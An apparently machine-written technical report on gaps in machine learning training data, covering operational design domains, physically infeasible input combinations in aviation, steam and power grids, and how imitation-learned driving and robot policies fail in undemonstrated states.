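# Unsampled regions in machine learning data: how physics and operating limits create them, and when they matter

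## What it means for a region of input space to be unsampled

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas conventional software follows rules that an engineer writes. In supervised learning, the kind that aviation regulators have examined most closely, a developer collects inputs paired with correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The examples never fill the input space, which is the set of all inputs the model could receive. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French and Canadian research programme with industrial partners in aeronautics, rail and the car industry, lists this among the errors built into the technique. Because the training data are "only a sample of the input space", the function that fits them best may differ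 from the best function available.

An unsampled region is a part of input space that holds no examples. Some regions are empty because the inputs cannot occur, and others because nobody collected them. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe needs to know why each region is empty.

### A hole that two inputs can make

A hypothetical model predicts how many metres of runway an airliner needs for take-off. It uses two inputs, airfield elevation and air temperature, with weight, wind and runway surface held fixed. The model's *input space* is the set of all pairs of numbers the inputs could formally take, even those with a temperature of −300 °C, which is below absolute zero. A *sample* is one recorded take-off, a single point in that space.

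Suppose an airline recorded 100,000 take-offs between April and the following March. Nearly all were from airports below 4,000 feet, in temperatures from −20 to 40 °C. About 200 were from an airport at 8,000 feet, on a route the airline opened in November, so the records contain no warm-weather take-offs there. A developer fits a model to 80,000 take-offs picked at random (the *training set*) and measures the model's errors on the other 20,000 (the *test set*).

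Each input looks well sampled on its own. The data include thousands of warm days and a fair number of take-offs from high airports, but no warm-day take-offs from high airports. A rough calculation shows how this gap can cause errors. An aircraft must reach a higher true speed to lift off in thin air, and jet thrust falls roughly in proportion to air density, so the take-off run grows roughly with the inverse square of density. If the run is 1,500 metres at sea level and 15 °C, this rule gives about 1,350 metres at sea level and 0 °C, 1,660 at sea level and 30 °C, and 2,440 at 8,000 feet and 0 °C. A model that simply adds the effect of heat, learned at sea level, to the 0 °C figure for the high airport predicts about 2,755 metres for a 30 °C day there, some 250 metres less than the 3,010 the rule gives. The developer's 20,000 test take-offs include none that could reveal the error.

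### Why the test set has the same holes

The test set fails her because she drew it from the same records as the training set. What she measures on it is an average error, which estimates the model's expected error. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write that expectation as

R(h) = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

where h is the model, L the loss (a number for how far the output h(x) is from the true value y), and f the probability density of the data. If the collection process never produces inputs from some region, f is zero there, and the region adds nothing to the integral however wrong the model is. Enlarging the test set does not help as long as the new samples come from the same process.

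Regions that the process rarely reaches cause almost as much trouble. The chance that n independent samples all miss a region of probability p is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p. If one take-off in 100,000 happens below −20 °C, the chance of missing this cold region is about 45 per cent for the 80,000 training samples and about 82 per cent for the 20,000 test samples. If one cold take-off lands in the test set and the model gets it badly wrong, the measured failure rate rises by only one part in 20,000, which is too little to notice.

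Careful splitting of a dataset can test a model on new examples, but not under conditions the dataset lacks. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find the runway in pictures taken on approach. They used 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing, because near-identical pictures of one runway in both the training and test sets would inflate the measured performance. This split tested the detector on new runways but not in fog, since the pictures were synthetic and the specified conditions were clear daylight. To test the effects of fog, blur and sensor noise, they altered the test pictures artificially. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that test data that do not match the conditions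 of use give a wrong estimate of performance in the field, and that the error stays hidden unless somebody analyses the model's behaviour under those conditions specifically.

### The boundaries that matter

Whether an unsampled region needs filling depends partly on where engineers intend the system to work. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of specified conditions under which they intend a system, or part of it, to function. The term comes from the car industry, where the standard SAE J3016 uses it for conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and road features. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for each "AI/ML constituent", meaning the hardware and software grouped around one or more models. How to write down an ODD is less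 settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language, arguing that developers have no further guidance.

Let the ODD of the take-off model run from sea level to 10,000 feet and from −40 to 50 °C. Drawn on the plane it is a rectangle, and part of the rectangle lies outside the *feasible region*, which is the part of input space that the physical world, correctly measured, can produce. The lower atmosphere cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so 50 °C at 10,000 feet would correspond to about 70 °C at sea level. No weather on Earth does that. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, accordingly note that ranges of parameters define a multi-dimensional region of which the real ODD is often only a subset.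 (Their own term "infeasible corner case" means something else: an extreme combination outside the intended function, which may be perfectly possible.)

A *void region* is a part of input space that contains no samples. It may lie between samples, like the band from 4,000 to 8,000 feet where the airline has no airport, or beyond them, like the hotter days at the high airport. A *distant cluster* is a group of possible inputs that a void region separates from most of the data. The winter take-offs at 8,000 feet form one, and did so even before November, when the records did not yet include any of them. Both definitions are working ones for this report and are not taken from a standard.

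Any finite set of points leaves space between them, so "contains no samples" only means something at a stated scale. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022), for example, uses a threshold of 50 samples within a radius of 0.08 around a point. A different radius would change the boundary of the unsampled region. The number of inputs matters even more. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data for an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Four of its inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft and the time to closest approach. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32 and 60 intervals gives about 6.1 million combinations, so even if every row fell in a different one, the data would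 fill less than a third of them.

The choice of input variables can also hide an unsampled region. If the airline recorded data only on dry runways, a plot of elevation against temperature would look just as full as before, and the gap would appear only when someone added runway surface as a third axis. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that reveal such an omission, meaning data that fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if its description included one more parameter.

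### Four kinds of gap

We now have five sets of inputs: those that are formally possible, those that are physically feasible, those inside the ODD, those that the system meets in operation, and those that somebody has sampled. A set need not lie inside the one listed before it. The written ODD can include physically impossible combinations, as the rectangle above does, and the system can meet inputs outside the ODD. Samples can lie outside it too. When Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training pictures against the ODD they had specified for landing, only 7,868 of them, about 64 per cent, were inside. Samples can also lie outside the feasible region, for example if a clerk has entered a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius.

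Comparing the sampled set with the other four gives four kinds of gap. The sorting is new here and carries no standard's authority.

| Kind of gap | Where it lies | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | Outside the feasible region, even if the written ODD includes it | 50 °C at 10,000 feet |
| Outside the ODD | Feasible, but beyond the conditions for which engineers intend the model | El Alto airport in Bolivia, above 13,000 feet |
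| Seldom reached | Feasible and inside the ODD, but normal operation rarely or never goes there | An airfield at 6,000 feet that crews use only for diversions |
| Uncollected | Feasible, inside the ODD and met in operation, but absent from the data | A warm day at the 8,000-foot airport |

A region can be missing from a dataset because the system seldom reaches it or because data collection missed it. An input that occurs once in ten years still occurs in operation, so telling the two cases apart requires a test. A workable one is to imagine a faithful record of normal operation, of the same length as the real dataset. If that record would probably contain the region, the gap is a failure of collection. If it probably would not, the gap comes from how the system operates, and more recording of the same kind will fill it slowly or not at all.

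The samples alone don't show which kind a gap is, because an empty region looks the same whatever the cause. Stefani and colleagues therefore distinguish between dependencies among inputs that follow from physical laws or kinematics and those that exist only as statistical patterns. A physical law can rule out a combination entirely, while a statistical pattern can at best suggest that the combination is rare, and may itself result from how the data were gathered.

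One gap can also have several causes. The data from the 8,000-foot airport contain nothing warmer than 20 °C. Ordinary summer days are missing because recording stopped in March. The hottest afternoons might be missing even with year-round recording, because airlines often schedule departures from hot, high airports in the cool of the morning. Temperatures of 50 °C are missing because the air doesn't get that hot at that altitude. On a plot, these all appear as one blank region, but another year of recording would fill only the cooler part of it.

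A gap's classification can change. In a notional example by Kaakai and colleagues, engineers had data from too few take-offs below sea level to train a model, so they restricted it to sea level and above. The region is now outside the model's ODD, but the constituent that contains the model still has to handle those take-offs by some other means.

### Which gaps carry risk

The kind of gap does not say how much harm it could do. For that the useful quantity is *inference risk*, the expected harm from a region in service. For a region A,

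risk(A) = P(an input falls in A) × P(harmful error, given an input in A) × severity

Varshney and Alemzadeh define risk as the expected value of cost. The formula gives the share of that expectation that comes from A, assuming for simplicity that harmful errors in A all cost about the same. Abrecht and colleagues give the form more familiar in safety engineering, exposure times severity. The formula's middle factor separates how often the region occurs from how badly the model does in it. Exposure has to be estimated from operation, because the training data would give a frequency of zero for an uncollected region.

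Two gaps in the take-off example show that risk depends little on a gap's size. The band below −20 °C covers 22 per cent of the ODD rectangle, but only one take-off in 100,000 falls there. Cold, dense air shortens the run and leaves plenty of spare runway, so if we suppose that only one prediction in 1,000 is wrong enough to matter, there is one harmful error in 100 million take-offs. Warm weather at the high airport, say 20 to 35 °C between 7,500 and 8,500 feet, covers less than 2 per cent of the rectangle. But once the route runs all year, one take-off in 200 is from that airport and perhaps one in five of those is on a warm day, so exposure is one in 1,000. If one such take-off in 100 has so little runway to spare that a 250-metre shortfall matters, the rate of harmful errors is one in 100,000. The harm in both cases is a runway overrun, so the small gap carries a thousand times the risk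 of the large one. The corner at 50 °C and 10,000 feet is physically impossible, so it carries no risk unless a faulty thermometer produces a reading there.

Severity can reverse such a ranking. Abrecht and colleagues observe that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as frequent mild ones, but standard training ignores this difference because the usual loss functions weight every sample equally. For the take-off model, the direction of the error also matters, because the airline carries less payload than it could if the predicted distance is too long, whereas the aircraft can run off the end of the runway if it is too short.

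The middle factor is the hardest to estimate. As Dario and colleagues note, models handle some inputs correctly that are unlike anything in their training data. They also fail on some inputs that closely resemble it. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* likewise found that well-sampled regions can be unreliable near a classifier's decision boundary, the line where its output switches from one class to another. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019), a paper on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software), therefore goes too far in stating that models work well only where training samples are sufficient. Its recommendation to reject inputs from anywhere else is still a prudent default for safety-critical functions.

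In a void, the model's output depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions its designers built into the function's form, such as smoothness or additivity. Those assumptions may be right. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat doubt about them as epistemic uncertainty, which they distinguish from risk because the probabilities are unknown. The error probability in the formula is therefore usually a judgement for an unsampled region, and is best given as a range. The width of that range doesn't matter where exposure is zero, but at the high airport in summer, a hundredfold range in the error probability means a hundredfold range in the risk.

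## Combinations of inputs that physics rules out

Physically impossible regions carry no risk while the sensors work, so an engineer can leave them empty once she knows where they are. She cannot find them from the range of each input alone, because physics mostly restricts how inputs combine.

### Equations and inequalities

The inputs can be represented as a point x in a box whose sides are the inputs' ranges. An equation between the inputs, g(x) = 0, fixes one input once the others are chosen. The possible points form a curve if there are two inputs, a surface if there are three, and in general a set with one dimension fewer than the box. Each further independent equation removes another dimension. Such a set has no volume, so a point picked uniformly at random from the box has zero probability of landing on it.

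An inequality, h(x) ≤ 0, removes part of the box, and the region that remains has the same dimension as the box. Vepsäläinen (2026) discusses two such conditions in presenting *SYNTHICS*, a method for generating artificial datasets that resemble physics equations. A moving source must have a speed v below the speed of light c, and the diffraction formula θ = arcsin(λ/nd), for light of wavelength λ and a grating described by n and d, has a solution only if λ ≤ nd. If every symbol, even c, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, v exceeds c in half of the draws. For the grating, the probability that λ is below nd equals the average of nd, which is ½ × ½ = ¼, so three-quarters of the draws are invalid. Vepsäläinen warns that naive uniform sampling produces a large proportion of invalid outputs.

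Only the speed limit makes the inputs themselves impossible. Light with a wavelength above nd can still shine on a grating, but the formula has no solution for the angle. A model that takes wavelength as an input could be given such a case in use.

### Altitude and air pressure

Suppose a model takes an aircraft's height above sea level and the static pressure (the pressure of the undisturbed air around it) as two separate inputs. The pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above, so it falls with height at the rate ρg, where ρ is the air's density and g the acceleration due to gravity. The gas law makes ρ proportional to p/T. If the temperature T starts at 288.15 K at sea level and drops by 6.5 K per kilometre, integration gives

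p = 1013.25 × (1 − 6.8754 × 10⁻⁶ h)^5.2559

with p in hectopascals (hPa) and h in feet. Engineers Edge's *Standard Atmospheric Data for Altitude and Temperature for U.S* has the same formula in other units and puts its range of accuracy at −16,500 to 36,000 feet. The pressure comes to 1,013 hPa at sea level, 697 at 10,000 feet and 466 at 20,000 feet.

If we divide the heights from 0 to 20,000 feet and the pressures from 460 to 1,020 hPa into ten equal intervals each, the curve of pressure against height passes through 19 of the 100 cells. No steadily falling curve could pass through more. It starts in one cell and enters a new one only by crossing one of the nine vertical or nine horizontal lines inside the grid. Since it never turns back, it crosses each line at most once, so it can reach at most 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 cells. With n intervals on each axis, the limit is 2n − 1 of the n² cells, so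 a finer grid has a larger share of empty cells. At 100 intervals, the curve reaches at most 2 per cent of the cells, however many flights the airline records.

Real air departs from these values, which Engineering ToolBox's *U.S. Standard Atmosphere* describes as an average. Weather raises and lowers the pressure at sea level, and temperature affects the pressure higher up. At 20,000 feet, the pressure is about 28 hPa lower than standard if the column of air is 20 °C colder than standard throughout. If we assume that pressure can differ from the standard value by up to 30 hPa at every height, the curve widens into a band that touches 28 cells. The other 72 stay void, but the edge of the band now rests on an estimate of how much weather changes the pressure, and the pressure in deep storms falls outside it.

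The width of the band also depends on how altitude is measured. A barometric altimeter calculates altitude from static pressure, so both inputs come from one measurement. When the crew sets it to the standard sea-level pressure, it applies the standard relation whatever the weather, and the data fall on the curve. If altitude comes from satellite navigation instead, data from the same flights spread over the band.

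A constraint this tight can expose clerical errors. *Table 1-6. U.S. Standard Atmosphere Heights and Temperatures* lists pressures of 549.2 hPa at 16,000 feet, 427.2 hPa at 17,000 feet and 506.0 hPa at 18,000 feet. Pressure falls with altitude, so it cannot be lower at 17,000 feet than at 18,000. The table also gives the pressure at 17,000 feet as 15.57 inches of mercury, which converts to 527 hPa.

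### Two clusters with nothing between them

Physics can also split the feasible region into separate pieces. At 100 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, liquid water has a density of about 958 kg/m³ and steam about 0.6 kg/m³. Pure water has no stable state in between, because a sample forced to an intermediate density separates into liquid and vapour. Density records at this pressure therefore form two groups with a wide gap between them. If a dataset contains only liquid water, the distant steam group is unsampled, and adding more liquid records will not gradually extend the data towards it.

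The void narrows as pressure rises, because boiling liquid becomes less dense and the steam above it becomes denser. It closes at the critical point (374 °C and 221 bar), where both have a density of about 322 kg/m³. Above that pressure, water can pass from a liquid-like to a steam-like density without a jump. Two clusters that look unconnected in data from one pressure may therefore be part of one connected region when pressure varies.

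Whether the void appears in a dataset depends on what the instrument measures. A gauge that averages density over a length of pipe filled half with steam and half with liquid water reads ½ × 958 + ½ × 0.6, or about 479 kg/m³, which is in the middle of the void. Other proportions of steam produce the rest of the values between the two densities. An engineer who used the void in a table for pure water to check readings from a boiler gauge would reject normal readings as impossible.

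Camilo da Silva, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Close to Reality* that enlarging a dataset by interpolating between existing records can generate infeasible ones. For example, the midpoint between the standard pressures at sea level and at 20,000 feet is 739 hPa at 10,000 feet, which is 43 hPa above the standard value for that altitude and outside the weather band. This problem arises wherever a straight line between two feasible points leaves the feasible region.

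### How little of a power grid's input range is feasible

Researchers have quantified the infeasible part of the input space for power grids. They train models to assess quickly whether a grid is operating securely. Historical records contain few abnormal states, so they generate much of the data by simulation. The inputs are the active power (the power that does useful work) and the voltage set at each generator. The power-flow equations determine the rest of the grid's state. At every bus, or node, generation minus demand must equal the power that leaves along the lines, and the flow on each line depends on the voltages at its two ends. An operating point is feasible if it satisfies these equations and keeps voltages, generator outputs and line flows within their limits.

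Searching the nominal ranges point by point is impractical. A standard test network with 118 buses has 72 inputs, so trying every combination of ten values for each would require 10⁷² power-flow calculations. In *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications*, Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) removed large parts of the box formed by these ranges where they could prove that no point is feasible. They used a *convex relaxation*, which replaces the products of voltages in the equations with looser conditions. The points that meet these conditions form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every feasible point meets the looser conditions, so any point that fails them is infeasible.

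In the first step, *bound tightening*, Venzke and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest values that each voltage, and each difference in voltage angle along a line, could take under the looser conditions, and narrowed the ranges to match. Because narrowing one range can allow another to be narrowed, they repeated the calculation up to three times. They then narrowed the input ranges, which left a smaller box.

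They trimmed this box with *separating hyperplanes*, flat cuts through a space of many dimensions. They picked a random point x̂ in the remaining space and found the nearest point x* that met the looser conditions. If the two differed, they cut through x* at right angles to the line joining them and discarded everything on x̂'s side. This removes no feasible points. If a feasible point lay on that side, then by convexity the whole line from x* to that point would meet the looser conditions, and the part of it close to x* would be nearer to x̂ than x* is, contradicting the choice of x* as the nearest point. An older method removed only a ball around x̂. In a comparison that used only generator power as inputs, 50 rounds left about a tenth of the space with balls and about one part in 100,000 with hyperplanes.

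Venzke and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds on the full set of inputs and obtained the volumes below, given as shares of the original box's volume. The last column, calculated here from their figures, shows how far every input's range would have to shrink to give the same final volume.

| Test network | Inputs | Left after bound tightening | Left after hyperplanes | Equivalent share of each range |
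|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 buses | 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 43% |
| 30 buses | 7 | 6.2 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 19% |
| 118 buses | 72 | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 58% |
| 200 buses | 69 | 0.93 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 71% |
| 300 buses | 125 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 48% |

The median remaining share over the 15 cases was 7.0 × 10⁻⁸, so a uniform draw from the nominal ranges would land in the remaining region about once in 14 million tries. These values are upper limits on the feasible share, apart from a numerical error of less than a factor of ten, because the relaxed set is larger than the true one. Four of the larger networks also used up all 1,000 rounds, so more cuts would have shrunk their remaining regions further. In the 300-bus network, 10,000 draws from the remaining region yielded few, if any, feasible points.

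The smallest figures are due in large part to the number of inputs. Keeping just under half the range of each of 125 inputs reduces the volume to 10⁻⁴⁰ of the full space. Moderate restrictions on each input can therefore leave almost all of a large input space empty.

The volumes reflect both the power-flow equations and the equipment's limits, and Venzke and colleagues give no separate figure for either, so the result cannot be attributed to physics alone. *PFΔ* (2025), a collection of 859,800 solved power-flow cases, keeps the equations but drops the limits on line flows, on voltages at buses without voltage control, and on generators' reactive power (the power that swings back and forth without doing work). A state with an overloaded line can therefore be a valid sample in PFΔ, although it is infeasible under Venzke and colleagues' definition.

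Some empty parts of grid datasets come from the sampling alone. *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* (Baù, Perbellini and Grillo, 2025) confirms that most of the range of possible loads can be infeasible, especially in larger grids. It also shows that when loads are drawn independently, their variations largely cancel out, so total demand hardly varies. With 100 equal loads, each drawn uniformly from within 20 per cent of its normal value, the standard deviation of the total is only about 1.2 per cent. A total 5 per cent above normal will almost never appear in the data, although a cold evening could easily produce it. Baù and colleagues therefore choose the total first and then draw individual loads to match. Where the resulting loads are infeasible, they let the solver adjust them with a large penalty instead of discarding the case.

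### Three strengths of "impossible"

Engineers and researchers often use "infeasible" for inputs that are impossible for quite different reasons. Camilo da Silva and colleagues define a "violation space" of points that break physical laws, regulations or common-sense rules, such as a patient with negative blood pressure or a loan applicant under 18. The second example could still appear in real data, because a 17-year-old can submit a loan application. An assessor needs to know what would have to change before an input could occur.

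A law of nature is the strongest reason to leave a region empty. For example, power has to balance at every bus in every grid. A region that such a law rules out stays empty as long as the instruments work and measure the quantity the law describes. The gauge on the boiler pipe doesn't measure that quantity.

A **performance limit of today's equipment** holds only until somebody builds something better or pushes the existing equipment past its rating. No airliner in service in 1965 cruised above 45,000 feet, but Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, cruised at up to 60,000 feet. An existing power line can carry more than its rated power for a while as it heats up and sags. A grid security model trained only on states within the ratings would first be given an overloaded state during a fault, when operators most need it to be right.

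The weakest ground for ruling out a combination is **an assumption in the engineer's model**. Suppose she ruled out the 81 cells that the standard-atmosphere curve misses. In a storm with a sea-level pressure of 950 hPa, an aircraft at 3,500 feet would measure about 836 hPa, which falls in one of those cells. Her mistake would be treating the standard atmosphere, which is an average, as a physical law.

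Rules learned from data can also exclude valid inputs. To find the valid inputs of each equation, Vepsäläinen tested 1,000 random points and set the thresholds of candidate rules so that about 95 per cent of the valid points satisfied them. This turned the physical limit v < c into v < 0.94c. Losing some valid points does little harm when the aim is to generate artificial datasets, but the learned rule would exclude protons that physicists routinely accelerate past 0.94c.

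Software can add unstated assumptions to a dataset. For two of the datasets in *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025), the researchers varied the load at each bus by up to 50 per cent and kept only the cases in which the solver converged. A solver can fail to converge even when a solution exists, so some of the missing cases may be physically possible.

One dataset can combine constraints from physical laws, equipment limits and chosen safety margins. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) used bound tightening and hyperplanes to find operating points near the edge of secure operation. They required power to balance, which is a physical law, and voltages and line flows to stay within equipment ratings. They also required a damping ratio, which measures how fast oscillations die away after a small disturbance, of at least 3 per cent.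 If the ratio is below zero, the oscillations grow and the grid is unstable. Between zero and 3 per cent, the oscillations still die away and a grid can operate, so those points are classed as insecure only because of the chosen safety margin.

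## States that a moving scene or a controlled system seldom passes through

Many inputs that physics allows never appear in years of recordings. Most datasets for aircraft, cars and robots consist of trajectories, in which each state leads to the next by x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x is the state (position, speed and so on), u is the control applied and f is the dynamics. A state can appear in the data only if the controls used in some recording lead to it from the state where that recording began.

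When a model's inputs span two moments, limits on how fast a system changes leave much of the input space empty. Suppose a model takes an airliner's altitude now and its altitude ten seconds ago, each between 0 and 40,000 feet. If the aircraft never climbs or descends faster than 3,000 feet per minute on ordinary flights, the two values differ by at most 500 feet, and the data from those flights lie in a band along the diagonal that covers about 2.5 per cent of the square. After a loss of cabin pressure, a crew may descend at 6,000 feet per minute, which produces pairs outside the band.

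### Many frames from few approaches

Successive states are also nearly identical. Suppose a camera on an airliner records the last three minutes of 100 approaches at 10 frames per second, which gives 180,000 pictures. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft moves 7 metres between frames, so at 5 kilometres from the runway, the runway's image grows by only about 0.14 per cent per frame. For anything that stays fixed during an approach, such as the airport or the position of the sun, the dataset holds only 100 samples.

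For things that vary during an approach, statisticians calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average. With n frames in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between frames in the same group, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here n is 180,000 and m is 1,800. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 200, and recording at 20 frames per second would barely change it.

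The chance of recording a rare condition also depends on the number of approaches. If the sun is low behind the runway on one approach in 100, the chance that all 100 recordings miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Using the number of frames in that formula would wrongly give a chance close to zero.

Published sample counts shrink in the same way when counted by incident. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) retrained a driving model on about 51,000 new simulator samples, taken from windows of 40 or 80 frames (two or four seconds) around moments when the model got into trouble. If they kept the windows whole, the samples come from roughly 640 to 1,300 incidents.

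Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether driving models can make a simple turn at a junction. In one simulator they ran 99 turns from eight slightly different starts each, 792 runs in all, and one model passed 57 per cent of them. The turns came from only 21 scenes, so Gao and colleagues resampled whole scenes and got a 95 per cent confidence interval of 42 to 72 per cent. About 42 independent runs would give an interval that wide, whereas 792 independent runs would give one of about 54 to 61 per cent.

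Developers therefore need to split such data by recording or by place, as Dario and colleagues did with their runway pictures. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose makers put each city entirely in one split.

### How careful control empties the dangerous states

Competent drivers and pilots avoid the states from which accidents start, so those states are missing from their recordings. A driver who never brakes harder than a = 3 m/s² needs a distance of at least v²/(2a) to stop from speed v, so she keeps at least that gap to a stopped obstacle. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the gap is 400/6, or about 67 metres, ignoring her reaction time. On a plot of speeds from 0 to 30 m/s against gaps from 0 to 150 metres, the region she avoids covers a third of the rectangle and stays empty however long she drives.

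A car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s², which stops it from 20 m/s in 25 metres. The driver never lets the gap fall below 67 metres at that speed, although hard braking would still prevent a collision at gaps between 25 and 67 metres. Below 25 metres, braking can only soften the impact.

Her recordings never contain a speed of 20 m/s at a gap of 20 metres, but a van creeping out of a side road 20 metres ahead creates that state at once. If we treat the van as stationary, the car hits it at about 9 m/s even with full braking. If the van comes out 40 metres ahead, braking at 5 m/s² is enough to stop in time, but a model that copies the driver and never brakes harder than 3 m/s² would hit it at about 13 m/s.

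Air traffic controllers normally keep cruising airliners at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Radar recordings of ordinary traffic therefore contain hardly any of the close encounters that a collision avoidance system has to handle.

Zhong and colleagues measured the resulting mismatch for SimLingo, a driving model that works from camera images. They used *time to collision*, the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes course or speed. Very short times were much more common when SimLingo drove by itself in simulation than in its training data, which a more capable driving program had produced. Collisions accounted for about 80 per cent of its failed routes. In one case, a fire truck was crossing a junction in plain view, and SimLingo kept accelerating until it hit the truck. Zhong and colleagues think this probably happened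 because the training data consisted mainly of junctions crossed without incident.

### Drift into states that nobody demonstrated

A learned controller can also enter the empty region through its own errors. Such a controller is called a *policy*, a function from observations to actions. In *imitation learning*, a developer fits the policy to recordings of an expert. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, treats this as ordinary supervised learning. If the cloned policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves slightly off the expert's path, where the policy has fewer training examples and is more likely to err again.

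Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on this effect that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Its expected total cost J(π) over T steps then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

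where J(π*) is the expert's cost. The policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time. After that it may be in states without examples and, at worst, go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these gives T²ε.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes T = 600 decisions in a one-minute drive. If ε is one in 10,000 and no mistake led to another, the policy would average 0.06 mistakes per drive. The bound allows an average of 36, and a policy that gets every decision wrong after its first mistake averages about 18.

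Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, as a remedy. A developer trains a first policy on the expert's recordings and lets it control the system. The expert then supplies the right action for each state the policy reached, and the developer adds these examples to the dataset, retrains on everything and repeats. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε_N, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected data and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irrecoverable, such as an aircraft stall at 200 feet, and then the guarantee is no better than it was without DAgger.

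More recent theory shows that the T² bound can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a policy fitted with logarithmic loss, which penalises giving low probability to the expert's action. The difference between the policy's and the expert's trajectory distributions, measured by squared Hellinger distance, is then at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. This bound does not include the number of steps in a trajectory, since |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of whole demonstrations, not frames.

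Such results require the policy to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is feasible for a choice between chess moves but not for a steering angle. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell the systems apart. A policy that imitates well enough to stabilise one system destabilises the other.

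This result covers policies that depend smoothly on the current state. It may not hold for policies that commit to several actions at a time, or for plain behaviour cloning if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. An expert who controls the system very precisely therefore produces data that is less useful than that of an expert who drifts a little and corrects.

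### How learned policies fare off the demonstrated path

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in the CARLA driving simulator, treats low error on held-out expert data as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive. Gao and colleagues show how large the gap between test scores and driving ability can be. NAVSIM, the benchmark developers mainly use for learned driving, scores four-second plans made at or near points on a human driver's recorded path. Four leading models succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of its turns. When the same models controlled the car throughout, in simulators built from real recordings, they passed 9 to 68 per cent of turns, even though the pass rule was easier.

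To find out what goes wrong, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry on turns that three models normally pass. Rotating it towards one side made between a fifth and a third of the turns fail, depending on the model, while rotating it towards the other side caused no failures. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. When they corrected the models' plans on failed turns by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, about half of the turns succeeded. A gap of a few degrees looks small on any plot of coverage, so an engineer who looked only for large gaps would miss it.

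Robot arms show similar drops. The benchmark *RoboRecover* (2026) starts policies from states produced by errors during a task. One policy succeeded in 98.83 per cent of trials from the usual starting positions and 48.00 per cent from the error states. Another did slightly worse from the usual positions, at 94.17 per cent, but had the benchmark's best recovery rate, 64.40 per cent. In *RARM* (2026), researchers displaced an arm mid-task. The best method's success rate fell from 95.6 per cent without displacement to 78.9 per cent at 10 centimetres and 48.2 per cent at 20.

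Even a state that the task requires can be missing from most demonstrations. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), which describes the winning entry in a robotics competition, gives the example of a stacking task in which the robot must hold two blocks in the air at once. The robot does so in only one of the organisers' 141 demonstrations.

DAgger is still widely used, and its reported gains are large. *Recova* (2026) reports a rise in mean success on real robot tasks from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent. Such totals can overstate what samples from the policy's own states contribute. Gao and colleagues raised a lane-keeping model's pass rate on turns from 19 to 76 per cent, but 32 of those 57 points came from an earlier stage that used only human driving logs. When they left out the samples from the policy's own states, pass rates on three benchmarks fell by 9 to 15 points, which is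 a better estimate of what those samples add.

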